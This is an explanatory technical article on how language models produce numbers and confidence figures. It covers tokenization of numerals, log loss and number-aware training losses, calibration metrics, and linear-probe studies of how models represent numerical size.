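# What numerical estimates from language models mean

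## What happens when a language model writes a number

A language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one, adding it to the passage and starting again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for estimates of quantities (the distance to the Moon, the cost of a bridge), levels of confidence in an answer, and probabilities of future events. The model produces these figures in the same way as the rest of its text, so we need to check whether they rest on knowledge or calculation, as we would assume an engineer's figures do.

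Suppose a user asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010, and the model replies, "Michio Sugeno. I am 70% confident." The reply is invented, but the question and its correct answer, Sugeno, come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short trivia questions from the AI company OpenAI (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

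### From text to tokens

The model handles this exchange as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed set. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. A word with a space in front of it may be a different token from the same word without one. Written numbers are split the same way, and "70" is one token or two, depending on the model.

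At each step, the model's output layer gives every token in the set a score, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(fᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(fⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where f is the logit and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and the model gives nearly the same reply every time. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, whether the token is "70" or a piece of "Sugeno", and adds it to the text before the next step.

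The probabilities come from training in next-token prediction. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. The penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The penalty does not directly depend on how far a wrong numeral is from the right one.

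A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a trivia question with another trivia question. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies or by rewarding replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI, these reasoning tokens do not appear in the answer text, so "70%" may follow hundreds of tokens that the user never sees.

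### Three candidates for the model's confidence

The figure in the reply is a stated probability, also called stated confidence because it concerns the correctness of the model's own answer. The model samples this figure from a probability distribution. *ConfTuner* (2025) proposes a way of training models to state their confidence that uses the softmax over the tokens 0 to 100 at the position where the figure will appear. Suppose that in the Sugeno reply the output layer gave probability 0.40 to "70", 0.30 to "80", 0.20 to "90" and 0.10 to "60". The 0.40 is the chance that the model writes "70", not an estimate of whether Sugeno won the award. The user reads 70, but the average of the distribution is 76, and a second run would more likely than not print a different figure. The printed figure doesn't show this spread, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence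 Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes recovering it by reading the probabilities behind each digit.

The token probability of the answer is a different quantity. Suppose the name takes four tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99. Their product, 0.52, is the probability of the whole string. Many researchers instead use the geometric mean, here 0.85, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Both figures describe one particular wording of the answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a claim with many possible wordings may get a low probability in each of them, however certain the claim is. For example, any probability assigned to "The winner was Prof. Sugeno" leaves less for "Michio Sugeno". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter, and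 *I-CALM* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probability of that letter.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers five open models had given to four sets of questions and changed only the text before them. The answers' mean token score (the geometric mean just described) was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure.

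To get a sampled frequency, a researcher asks a model the same question many times and counts how often the same answer comes back. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the share of runs that give the most common answer, so an answer that appears in 6 of 10 runs scores 0.6. According to the same paper, exact string matching understates agreement because one answer can take several forms. If the model in the example answers at temperature 1 without hidden reasoning, about 52 runs in 100 will contain exactly the four tokens above. Perhaps 29 more will name Sugeno in some other way, which gives a sampled frequency of 0.81. At a temperature near zero, the frequency would be close to 1 regardless of the model's knowledge.

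So one correct answer has a stated probability of 0.70, a token probability of 0.52 or 0.85, and a sampled frequency of 0.81. Hidden reasoning can make these numbers differ more. Once the reasoning has settled on Sugeno, the tokens of his name may each have a probability near 1, even though a fresh run might reach a different name. Researchers also combine the measures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the most common answer among several runs and averages the stated confidence of the runs that gave it. The names of the measures vary too. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for instance, calls them verbalized, probability-based and consistency-based confidence.

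Most users see only the stated figure. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models, although others in the thread still obtained some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI lists its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, among the models that do not accept the reasoning effort setting "none", which would turn reasoning off. If token probabilities are still unavailable for reasoning models, anyone outside the company who wants to check Astra's "70%" has to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers.

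### What the number would have to do

A numerical estimate should at least have the right order of magnitude. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so an answer of 400,000 km is 4% too high and good enough for most purposes. One extra zero makes that answer 4,000,000 km, which is too far off to be useful.

Probabilities need another test, because a single outcome cannot refute "70%". The usual test is calibration, which requires that about 70% of the claims a model gives 70% are true. More generally, Pr(correct | stated probability = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) explains that each question normally has only one observed outcome, so researchers have to group answers with similar stated probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the share of its answers that are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between the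 two, with each group weighted by its size.

Suppose six of ten trivia answers are right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to five of the answers, of which four are right, and 50% to the other five, of which two are right. Its confidence is 0.10 higher than the fraction of right answers in both groups (0.90 versus 0.80, and 0.50 versus 0.40), so its calibration error is 0.10.

The Brier score is computed without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Model A's four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, and its one wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. Its five answers at 50% add 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. The total is 2.10, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.21.

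Model B assigns 60% to every answer. Six of its ten answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. But a user can't tell from these figures which answers to check. Model B lacks discrimination, which is the degree to which right answers get higher figures than wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model B's AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. Model C ranks the answers exactly as Model A does, but its figures are inflated, with 95% in place of 90% and 85% in place of 50%.

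| | Figures stated | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Model B | always 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 95% and 85% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Model C is easier to repair than Model B, because lowering its figures without reordering them can remove the calibration error. No rescaling will make Model B informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes this kind of correction when it adjusts the temperature to improve calibration, and it notes that the AUROC does not change.

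The Brier score ranks Model A above Model B because it measures discrimination as well as calibration. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it holds. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Log loss is also proper, but calibration error is not, because a forecaster can bring it to zero, as Model B does, by leaving out everything it knows about individual questions.

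Two models can give the same confidence figure and deserve different amounts of trust, so a figure means little until someone has checked it against outcomes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several frontier models on reading charts and scored 102 answers from each. The average stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 97.9%, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average confidence, 97.8%, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as the OpenAI model, with an average confidence of 89.3%. This was one small test by a single author, with only 34 underlying questions.

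Coherence, the agreement of several probabilities with the rules of probability, can be checked without knowing the right answers. If the model gives a 70% probability that Sugeno won and, in a separate conversation, a 45% probability that someone else won, the two figures add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. Passing this check proves little on its own, since a model that gave 50% to every claim and its negation would also pass.

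The number should also depend on evidence about the question. A page from the award's records that names Sugeno should raise it, and a change in wording alone should not affect it. Kim and Kang ran a version of this test by giving models ready-made answers to rate. The models' stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it changed with how the correct answer was written.

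### Imitated words or computed quantities

Sceptics argue that language models learn to state confidence by imitating people. When the training text contains "I'm 70% sure", log loss rewards the model for predicting "70" because a person wrote it, and that person was describing confidence in their own knowledge. The loss doesn't compare the number with how often the model is right. On this view, the model learns when people say "70%", and the number becomes a phrase for sounding fairly sure.

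Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, studied how people use percentages in the text that language models learn to imitate. Of 100 sampled uses of "100%" from question-and-answer posts in a public training collection, 44 came with a negation, 22 expressed uncertainty ("I'm not 100% sure") and only three expressed complete certainty. Percentages in the collection cluster at round values, especially 50, 95 and 100. The team also added percentages to trivia prompts for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "I'm 90% sure it's...", the model answered correctly 57% of the time.

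Later observations fit this picture. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that models from different families stated high confidence in wrong answers. When a model had already said that it did not know, its stated confidence was near zero, so the number added little to the words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small post-trained models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) see good evidence that any link between stated confidence and accuracy comes from spurious features of the training data. They cite Zhou and colleagues, who wrote only that their findings "may suggest" mimicry. Zhou and colleagues put the numbers into the prompt and measured the answers that followed, so they did not test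 the numbers a model states about its own answers.

The opposing view is that a model needs to represent quantity and uncertainty to keep the same penalty low across a very large and varied body of text. To predict the numeral in a sentence about the distance to the Moon, it has to have learned roughly how far away the Moon is. To predict a name it does not know, it does best to spread its probability over the candidates in proportion to their chances, because log loss is a proper scoring rule and severely penalizes misplaced certainty. A model also predicts the figure in "I'm __% sure" better if it can tell a well-established claim from a doubtful one. Wei and colleagues found that models' stated confidence and the frequency of an answer over 100 runs both rose with accuracy, although the models consistently overstated their confidence.

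A rising curve fits both views, because people are also more confident about easy questions than hard ones, and a model that only imitated them would show the same pattern. The views lead to different predictions on tasks where models and people differ in reliability. As Lin and colleagues note, GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse than humans at multiplying three small numbers, so confidence copied from humans would misrepresent its accuracy on both tasks.

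Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's actual success rate on that type of problem, and then tested it on other kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers, its stated figures earned a Brier score of 0.220, where lower is better, against 0.341 for a fixed guess carried over from the training problems. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155 and the fixed guess 0.153. The first result is hard to explain as a copy of human habits, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to representations that the model already had before this extra training. With only 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no extra training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated. A sceptic can accept that and still reply that the model needed labelled examples of some kind before it used what it had learned in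 the figures it stated.

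## How numbers are split into tokens and scored in training

Developers choose the set of tokens before training, which determines whether the model receives "70" as one token or two. Most use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the set reaches the planned size. The merges depend on how often strings appear, not on their numerical value. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that OpenAI's token set for GPT-3 included some three-digit numbers but not others, with no clear pattern. For example, 710 might have its own token while 711 had to be built from smaller pieces.

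Many developers have since adopted more regular schemes. Google's PaLM, the early versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. These models split longer numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so only the last chunk can be shorter. *IGC* (2025) confirmed this for Llama 3.1. In the table, spaces mark token boundaries.

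| Written form | One token per digit | Chunks of three from the left | Chunks of three from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0 . 7 | 0 . 7 | 0 . 7 |
| 0.70 | 0 . 7 0 | 0 . 70 | 0 . 70 |
| 1234567 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 123 456 7 | 1 234 567 |
| 1,234,567 | 1 , 2 3 4 , 5 6 7 | 1 , 234 , 567 | 1 , 234 , 567 |

In a model with chunks, every whole percentage from 0 to 100 is a single token, so one softmax covers all the usual answers to "how confident are you?". In a model with digit tokens, a first token of "7" could lead to 7% or anything from 70% to 79%. For decimals, a model with chunks has to learn that the tokens "7" and "70" mean the same thing after the decimal point, because 0.7 and 0.70 have the same value.

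Large numbers are more awkward because a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. In the previous section's example of the distance to the Moon, 400000 km is a good estimate and 4000000 km is ten times larger and useless. Without commas, the numbers are split into "400 000" and "400 000 0", so the two answers differ only at the third token, which is "km" in the first and "0" in the second. With commas, they differ at the first token, which is "400" or "4".

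Singh and Strouse showed that the way numbers are split into tokens can change a model's accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% and GPT-4 84.4%. With commas, which force the digits to be grouped from the right, they solved 97.8% and 98.9%. In the problem 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping from the left splits the two numbers into 830 208 0 and 352 945 6 and the answer into 118 315 36, so the groups in the answer cover different place values from those in the numbers being added. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so the improvement is unlikely to come just from the models' familiarity with commas.

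The errors also followed a pattern. In a larger set of problems whose answer was longer than either number, GPT-3.5 solved only 8% without commas. It always got the first three digits right, and nearly all its wrong answers had an error in the fourth digit, the start of the second token. When Singh and Strouse had the model rewrite each problem with commas before solving it, accuracy was almost as high as on problems that came with commas. So the model could do the addition, and the errors came from the notation. These were models from March 2023, and the gap was smaller in larger models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave the best arithmetic. They also make sequences longer, as the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

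### Log loss ignores distance

Training scores a numeral one token at a time. Suppose the text contains "70" and two models each have a single token for every whole number up to 999. The first gives probability 0.3 to 70 and 0.7 to 71, and the second gives 0.3 to 70 and 0.7 to 5. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so both models receive a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.20, although the first will usually write 71 and the second 5.

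With digit tokens, the loss for "70" is −ln P(7) − ln P(0 | 7), where the second term is computed with the correct 7 already in place. A model that gives 0.3 to the correct first digit and 0.9 to the correct second digit has a loss of 1.20 + 0.11 = 1.31. A model that gives 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second has the same loss, even though it stays in the seventies nine times in ten, while the first model usually gets the tens digit wrong and may well write 20. Digit tokens can also make nearby numbers look unrelated. For example, 69 and 70 have no digit in common in the same place, but 10 and 70 both end in 0.

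*Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a fundamental limitation. According to the paper, log loss assumes a nominal scale, meaning that it treats numbers as labels with no order, like the names of colours. If the correct digit is 2, predicting 3 generally gives the same loss as predicting 9. This is true of any single example, but training averages the loss over many examples, and the average behaves differently.

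### Why near values still share probability

Suppose a certain kind of sentence, say a report of someone's resting pulse, appears many times in the training text. It says 70 in 40% of cases, 69 and 71 in 20% each, and 68 and 72 in 10% each. If p(n) is the share of sentences with the numeral n and q(n) is the probability that the model gives it, the average loss is

−Σ p(n) ln q(n) = −Σ p(n) ln p(n) + Σ p(n) ln [p(n)/q(n)].

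The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures its spread and does not depend on the model. The second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible model reproduces the whole distribution. The table compares that model with two others.

| | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.47 |
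| Too sure of 70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Misplaced probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 3.13 |

On a sentence that contains 70, the model that matches the text and the model with misplaced probability both have a loss of 0.92. Their losses differ on sentences that contain 69 or 71. The two models that both had a loss of 1.20 also differ on other sentences. If the next sentence contains 71, the model that put most of its probability on 71 has a loss of 0.36, and the model that gave it no probability has an infinite loss. Log loss doesn't measure the distance between numbers, but nearby values still share probability because they occur in the same contexts.

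Splitting numbers into digit tokens doesn't change the result. The best model assigns a probability of 0.30 to 6 as the first digit and 0.70 to 7. After a 7, it assigns 0.57 to 0 as the second digit, 0.29 to 1 and 0.14 to 2. Multiplying the two digits' probabilities gives the original distribution (0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 for "70"), and the average loss is again 1.47.

Ignoring distance in this way is useful when the distance between two numbers means nothing. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that digits often serve as symbols, as in dates, addresses and serial numbers. If the correct emergency number is 911, then 912 is as wrong as any other number. Ignoring distance also means that the model learns how people write numbers, which is not quite the same as learning the quantities. If writers round pulse rates to 70, the best-scoring model gives 70 extra probability even when the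 actual rates are spread evenly around it.

But this argument describes the best distribution only for a context that recurs many times, and most contexts do not recur. The cost of a particular bridge may appear in only one sentence, and a model minimises its loss on that sentence by giving the figure a probability of 1. For a bridge that is not in the training text, the loss sets no target. The model has to generalise from other bridges, and it must have learned that where 70 could appear, 71 usually could too.

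*OmniPred* (2024), a study of language models trained to predict numerical outcomes, compared digit-by-digit output with a set of about 18,000 tokens, each standing for all the significant digits of a number. When the model trained on a single task, the average error in one group of tasks was 0.21 with digits and 0.73 with the large set. In another group, it was 0.17 with digits and 0.41 with the large set. When the model trained on many tasks together, both kinds of output had the same error, 0.15 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. The loss did not encode the order of the 18,000 tokens, so the model had to learn as much of it as it needed from the data, and training on many tasks provided enough data to do so.

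### Digits as ever finer bins

*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) analyses models that write a number digit by digit. Regression means predicting a number from other information, and a regression model usually ends in a layer that outputs one value. Song and Bahri replaced that layer with a small language model that writes digits, and trained it with ordinary log loss.

Each digit narrows the range the value can fall in. After "0.", the digit 7 places the value between 0.7 and 0.8, and a following 0 places it between 0.70 and 0.71. Three digits distinguish 1,000 bins using ten different tokens. The probability of a bin is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it, so the model can represent a distribution with two peaks, a gap in the middle or a long tail. A method that outputs a mean and a standard deviation assumes a bell curve and can't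 represent these shapes.

More digits are not always better. For numbers in binary, with k binary digits and N training examples, Song and Bahri proved that the expected squared error of the learned distribution is approximately

(2⁻²ᵏ/12) ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2ᵏ/N,

where f is the true density and f′ its slope. The first term is the error from bins too wide to follow the curve, and each extra digit divides it by four. The second is the error from having too few examples in each bin, and each extra digit doubles it. For a bell curve and 16,384 examples, the best choice was about five binary digits, or 32 bins, in the experiments as well as in the formula.

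The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to fit any set of bin probabilities exactly, including the noise in a small sample. With 1,024 examples and more than nine binary digits, an ordinary histogram layer had about the error that the formula predicts, but the digit-writing model's error was considerably lower. Song and Bahri suggest that the network or its training procedure favours smooth distributions and so doesn't fit the noise. If they are right, the network partly makes up for the loss, which ignores how close a wrong number is to the right one.

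On real-world prediction tasks, the model that writes out digits usually ranked cases better than the standard single-value layer. Its average log loss on new examples was below 0.7 on all 11 datasets that tested the whole predicted distribution. A method that combines several bell curves did better on some of these datasets, but its loss ranged from 0.05 to 7.49.

Chat models meet these conditions only partly. They may lack single-digit tokens, they often write other text before the number, and many have gone through reinforcement learning, in which a reward for the finished output replaces log loss. Song and Bahri did not test these differences. They warn that a model can give a tiny probability to an enormous number, and one such sample is enough to ruin an average over many runs.

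### Losses that measure distance

Several teams have added distance to the training loss directly. The Number Token Loss of Zausinger and colleagues applies wherever the text contains a number token. Its main version is

Σ pⱼ |y − vⱼ|,

where y is the correct value, vⱼ is the value of number token j and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives it. The developer multiplies this sum by a weight, 0.3 by default, and adds it to the log loss. In the example with the equal losses, the model that favours 71 gets a penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the model that favours 5 gets 0.7 × 65 = 45.5.

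Another version squares the difference between y and the model's average prediction. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same loss in *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware fine-tuning*. Unlike the main version, this loss can be zero even when the model gives no probability to the correct digit. If the correct digit is 4 and the model gives half its probability to 0 and half to 8, the average is 4 and the loss is zero.

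Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, use maximum mean discrepancy. For each number token i, with value vᵢ, rᵢ is the model's probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct number and 0 for the rest. The penalty is Σ Kᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ over all pairs of number tokens, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ)²/2σ²) and σ = 2. K is close to 1 for near neighbours, so surplus probability on 71 largely cancels the deficit on 70. The penalty is 0.12 for the model that favours 71 and 0.98 for the one that favours 5. It would also be 0.98 for a model that favoured 50, because K is nearly zero at that distance from 70. A second term, the "smooth" part of the name, penalizes abrupt changes in rᵢ between neighbouring numbers.

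Zheng and colleagues' Digit Entropy Loss treats all nine wrong digits alike, however far they are from the correct one. It adds the term Σ pₖ bₖ, summed over the ten digits, where pₖ is the model's probability for digit k. For the correct digit, bₖ is −ln sₖ, and for each of the others it is −ln(1 − sₖ), where sₖ = 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)) and zₖ is the digit's logit. The term falls as the model concentrates its probability on the correct digit. A further weighting increases the loss for errors in the higher places of a number.

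All three teams fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a particular kind of task. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| Added loss | Model | Task | Log loss alone | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Token Loss | T5, 220 million weights | Mathematics questions of the kinds seen in training | 64 | 75 |
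| Number Token Loss | T5, 220 million weights | Questions harder than those in training | 37 | 43 |
| Smooth MMD | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| Smooth MMD | Llama 3, 8 billion | Arithmetic | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth MMD | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Telling the time from pictures of clocks | 46.4 | 74.3 |
| Smooth MMD | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Questions about charts | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Digit Entropy Loss | CodeLlama, 7 billion | Average of seven mathematics tests | 45.2 | 49.0 |
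| Digit Entropy Loss | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Average of seven mathematics tests | 68.3 | 70.6 |

*HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, also tried the Number Token Loss and found better results than with ordinary fine-tuning on both quantities and probabilities. Such predictions are closer than arithmetic is to the estimates people ask chat models for.

### How much the missing distance matters

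Most gains for the larger models are between one and four percentage points. If log loss had prevented these models from learning which numbers are close together, adding a term that measures numerical distance should have helped far more. The big improvements came where a model had little relevant training data. The clock task had 11,520 training pictures and required a kind of output that the model had probably seldom been trained to produce. When Zausinger and colleagues trained T5 on only 100,000 arithmetic questions, the Number Token Loss raised accuracy from 34% to 43% and cut the average error from 2.15 to 0.91. This agrees with the *OmniPred* result, where the disadvantage of unordered tokens disappeared as the data grew.

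Even these gains don't all come from using the distances between numbers. Zuo and colleagues repeated their training with the number values shuffled among the tokens, so that the loss might treat 3 and 8 as neighbours and 3 and 4 as far apart. They left out the smoothness term for this test. On the clocks, accuracy was 46.4% with log loss alone, 68.0% with shuffled values and 68.6% with the true ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 55.0%, 56.2% and 57.2%. Zuo and colleagues stress that the true distances were best on all five tasks, but the shuffled version kept nearly all of the gain on clocks and about half of it on GSM8K. Much of the gain seems to come from putting extra weight on the number tokens, whatever form that weight takes.

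Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they put distance back into their own loss. The average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the seven tests fell from 55.1% to 54.3%, still above the 52.9% for log loss alone. On GSM8K, the Number Token Loss raised this model's accuracy slightly, from 54.0% to 55.1%, but the average distance of its answers from the truth, measured on a logarithmic scale, also rose, from 0.72 to 0.78. Wrong answers moved further away on average, although the loss is designed to bring them closer, perhaps because it scores each digit separately and a small error in an early digit is a large error in the number.

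The tokenizer matters here too. In the comparison by Zuo and colleagues, the Number Token Loss improved both Qwen models, which use digit tokens, on GSM8K and on arithmetic. It made SmolLM3 and Llama 3, which have tokens for numbers up to 999, worse on both, and Llama 3 dropped from 55.7% to 48.1% on GSM8K. These drops are weak evidence against the method itself, because Zuo and colleagues chose the weight of the loss term on Qwen models, where the largest possible distance is 9. With distances of several hundred, the same weight may make the penalty much larger than the log loss. All of these losses score tokens one at a time rather than the number as a whole. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning for digit-by-digit regression to address this.

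Nearly all these tests have one exact answer, which an estimate usually lacks. In the pulse example, the Number Token Loss gives the true distribution an average penalty of 1.20, but a model that always predicts 70 gets only 0.80. The penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the median, so it is not a proper scoring rule, and it trains the model towards more certainty than the data support. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect in mathematics answers, where the Number Token Loss clearly lowered the entropy of the digits. Their own loss is also designed to sharpen predictions, though it does so less strongly. This does little harm in arithmetic, but a forecaster needs the spread of possible values. The smooth MMD penalty does not have this bias, because its average over noisy examples is lowest at the true distribution, as with log loss.

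## What models learn about the size of numbers

Log loss ignores the distance between numbers, so a model has to learn from its training text that 580 is close to 570 and far from 5. Researchers test whether it has learned this by examining its activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes for each token. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers per token. If the activations contain no trace of a numeral's size, the model treats numerals as labels without an order.

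### How a linear probe works

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a model's activations by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. To build one, researchers run many numerals through the model, record the activations at the last token of each, and choose the weights that best predict the known values. They then test the probe on numerals they held back.

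Because numbers vary over many orders of magnitude, the probe usually predicts a number's base-2 logarithm, which is 9.18 for 580. Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, and the probe had weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 3. If the activations after "580" are 2.5 and 1.2, the probe gives 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.2 + 3 = 9.2. This is the logarithm of about 588, an estimate 1.4% too high.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of examples by accident, so careful studies include controls. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 and Mistral models processing addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. As a control, they also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that was not in the problem, and these probes consistently did worse.

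Even a well-tested probe shows only that the information is present. The researcher chose the probe's weights, and the model's later layers may never combine the activations in that way. For example, Zhu and colleagues' probes could read the first number's value at every later token of the question, including ordinary words. But when they replaced the activations at those words with activations from a problem with a different number, the model's answer hardly changed. Replacing activations had much effect only at the tokens of the numbers and the last token of the question.

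A probe may also pick up something other than its target. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, give the example of 23 × 17 = 391. The last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be reading the 21 instead. The team probed three models for dozens of quantities that occur in addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and sums. The probes found the quantity in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. The team then also required that the activations form a definite shape, that the shape belong to that quantity rather than a related one, and that the model's output depend on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases met all the conditions. They regard this count as conservative because each case had to pass several thresholds.

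### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) compared what probes can read from models with what the models answer. They created 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits before the decimal point and wrote one number in each pair in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They used 8,000 pairs for training and 1,600 for the final test.

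A probe on one layer of Mistral 7B recovered the numbers in both notations with a median error of about 2.3%. For 570, that would mean an estimate of about 557 or 583. On numbers from scientific papers, the median error was about 19%, and the probe explained only half of the variation in their logarithms. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many more roles in papers and that the model may represent these roles differently, which a single linear probe cannot capture.

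An error of 2.3% is too large to separate 570 from 580, which differ by less than 2%. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing their estimated sizes worked no better than guessing. So the team trained another probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict directly which number was larger. It was right for 93.5% to 98.9% of the test pairs, depending on the model, but it also did worse on close pairs. The models' own answers were much less accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons.

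| Model | Probe | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
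| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 92.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 94.2 | – | – |

Guessing which of two numbers is larger would give 50% accuracy. The models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation, so their errors came from mixing notations. OpenAI does not release GPT-4.1's activations, so nobody outside the company can probe it.

The prompt helps explain the gap between the first two columns. The probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, but the model saw only one worked example before answering. The correct answer in that example was the second number, and Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When the team swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. These two models were copying the position of the answer instead of comparing the numbers. More examples in the prompt helped every model, though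 the benefit levelled off at around five. Even then, the small models performed close to chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, while the two GPT models got 75% to 85% of such pairs right.

Fine-tuning the models on the training pairs, which gives them the same advantage as the probe, raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the probe. So most of the errors came from the models not using information that they already contained or could quickly learn to extract.

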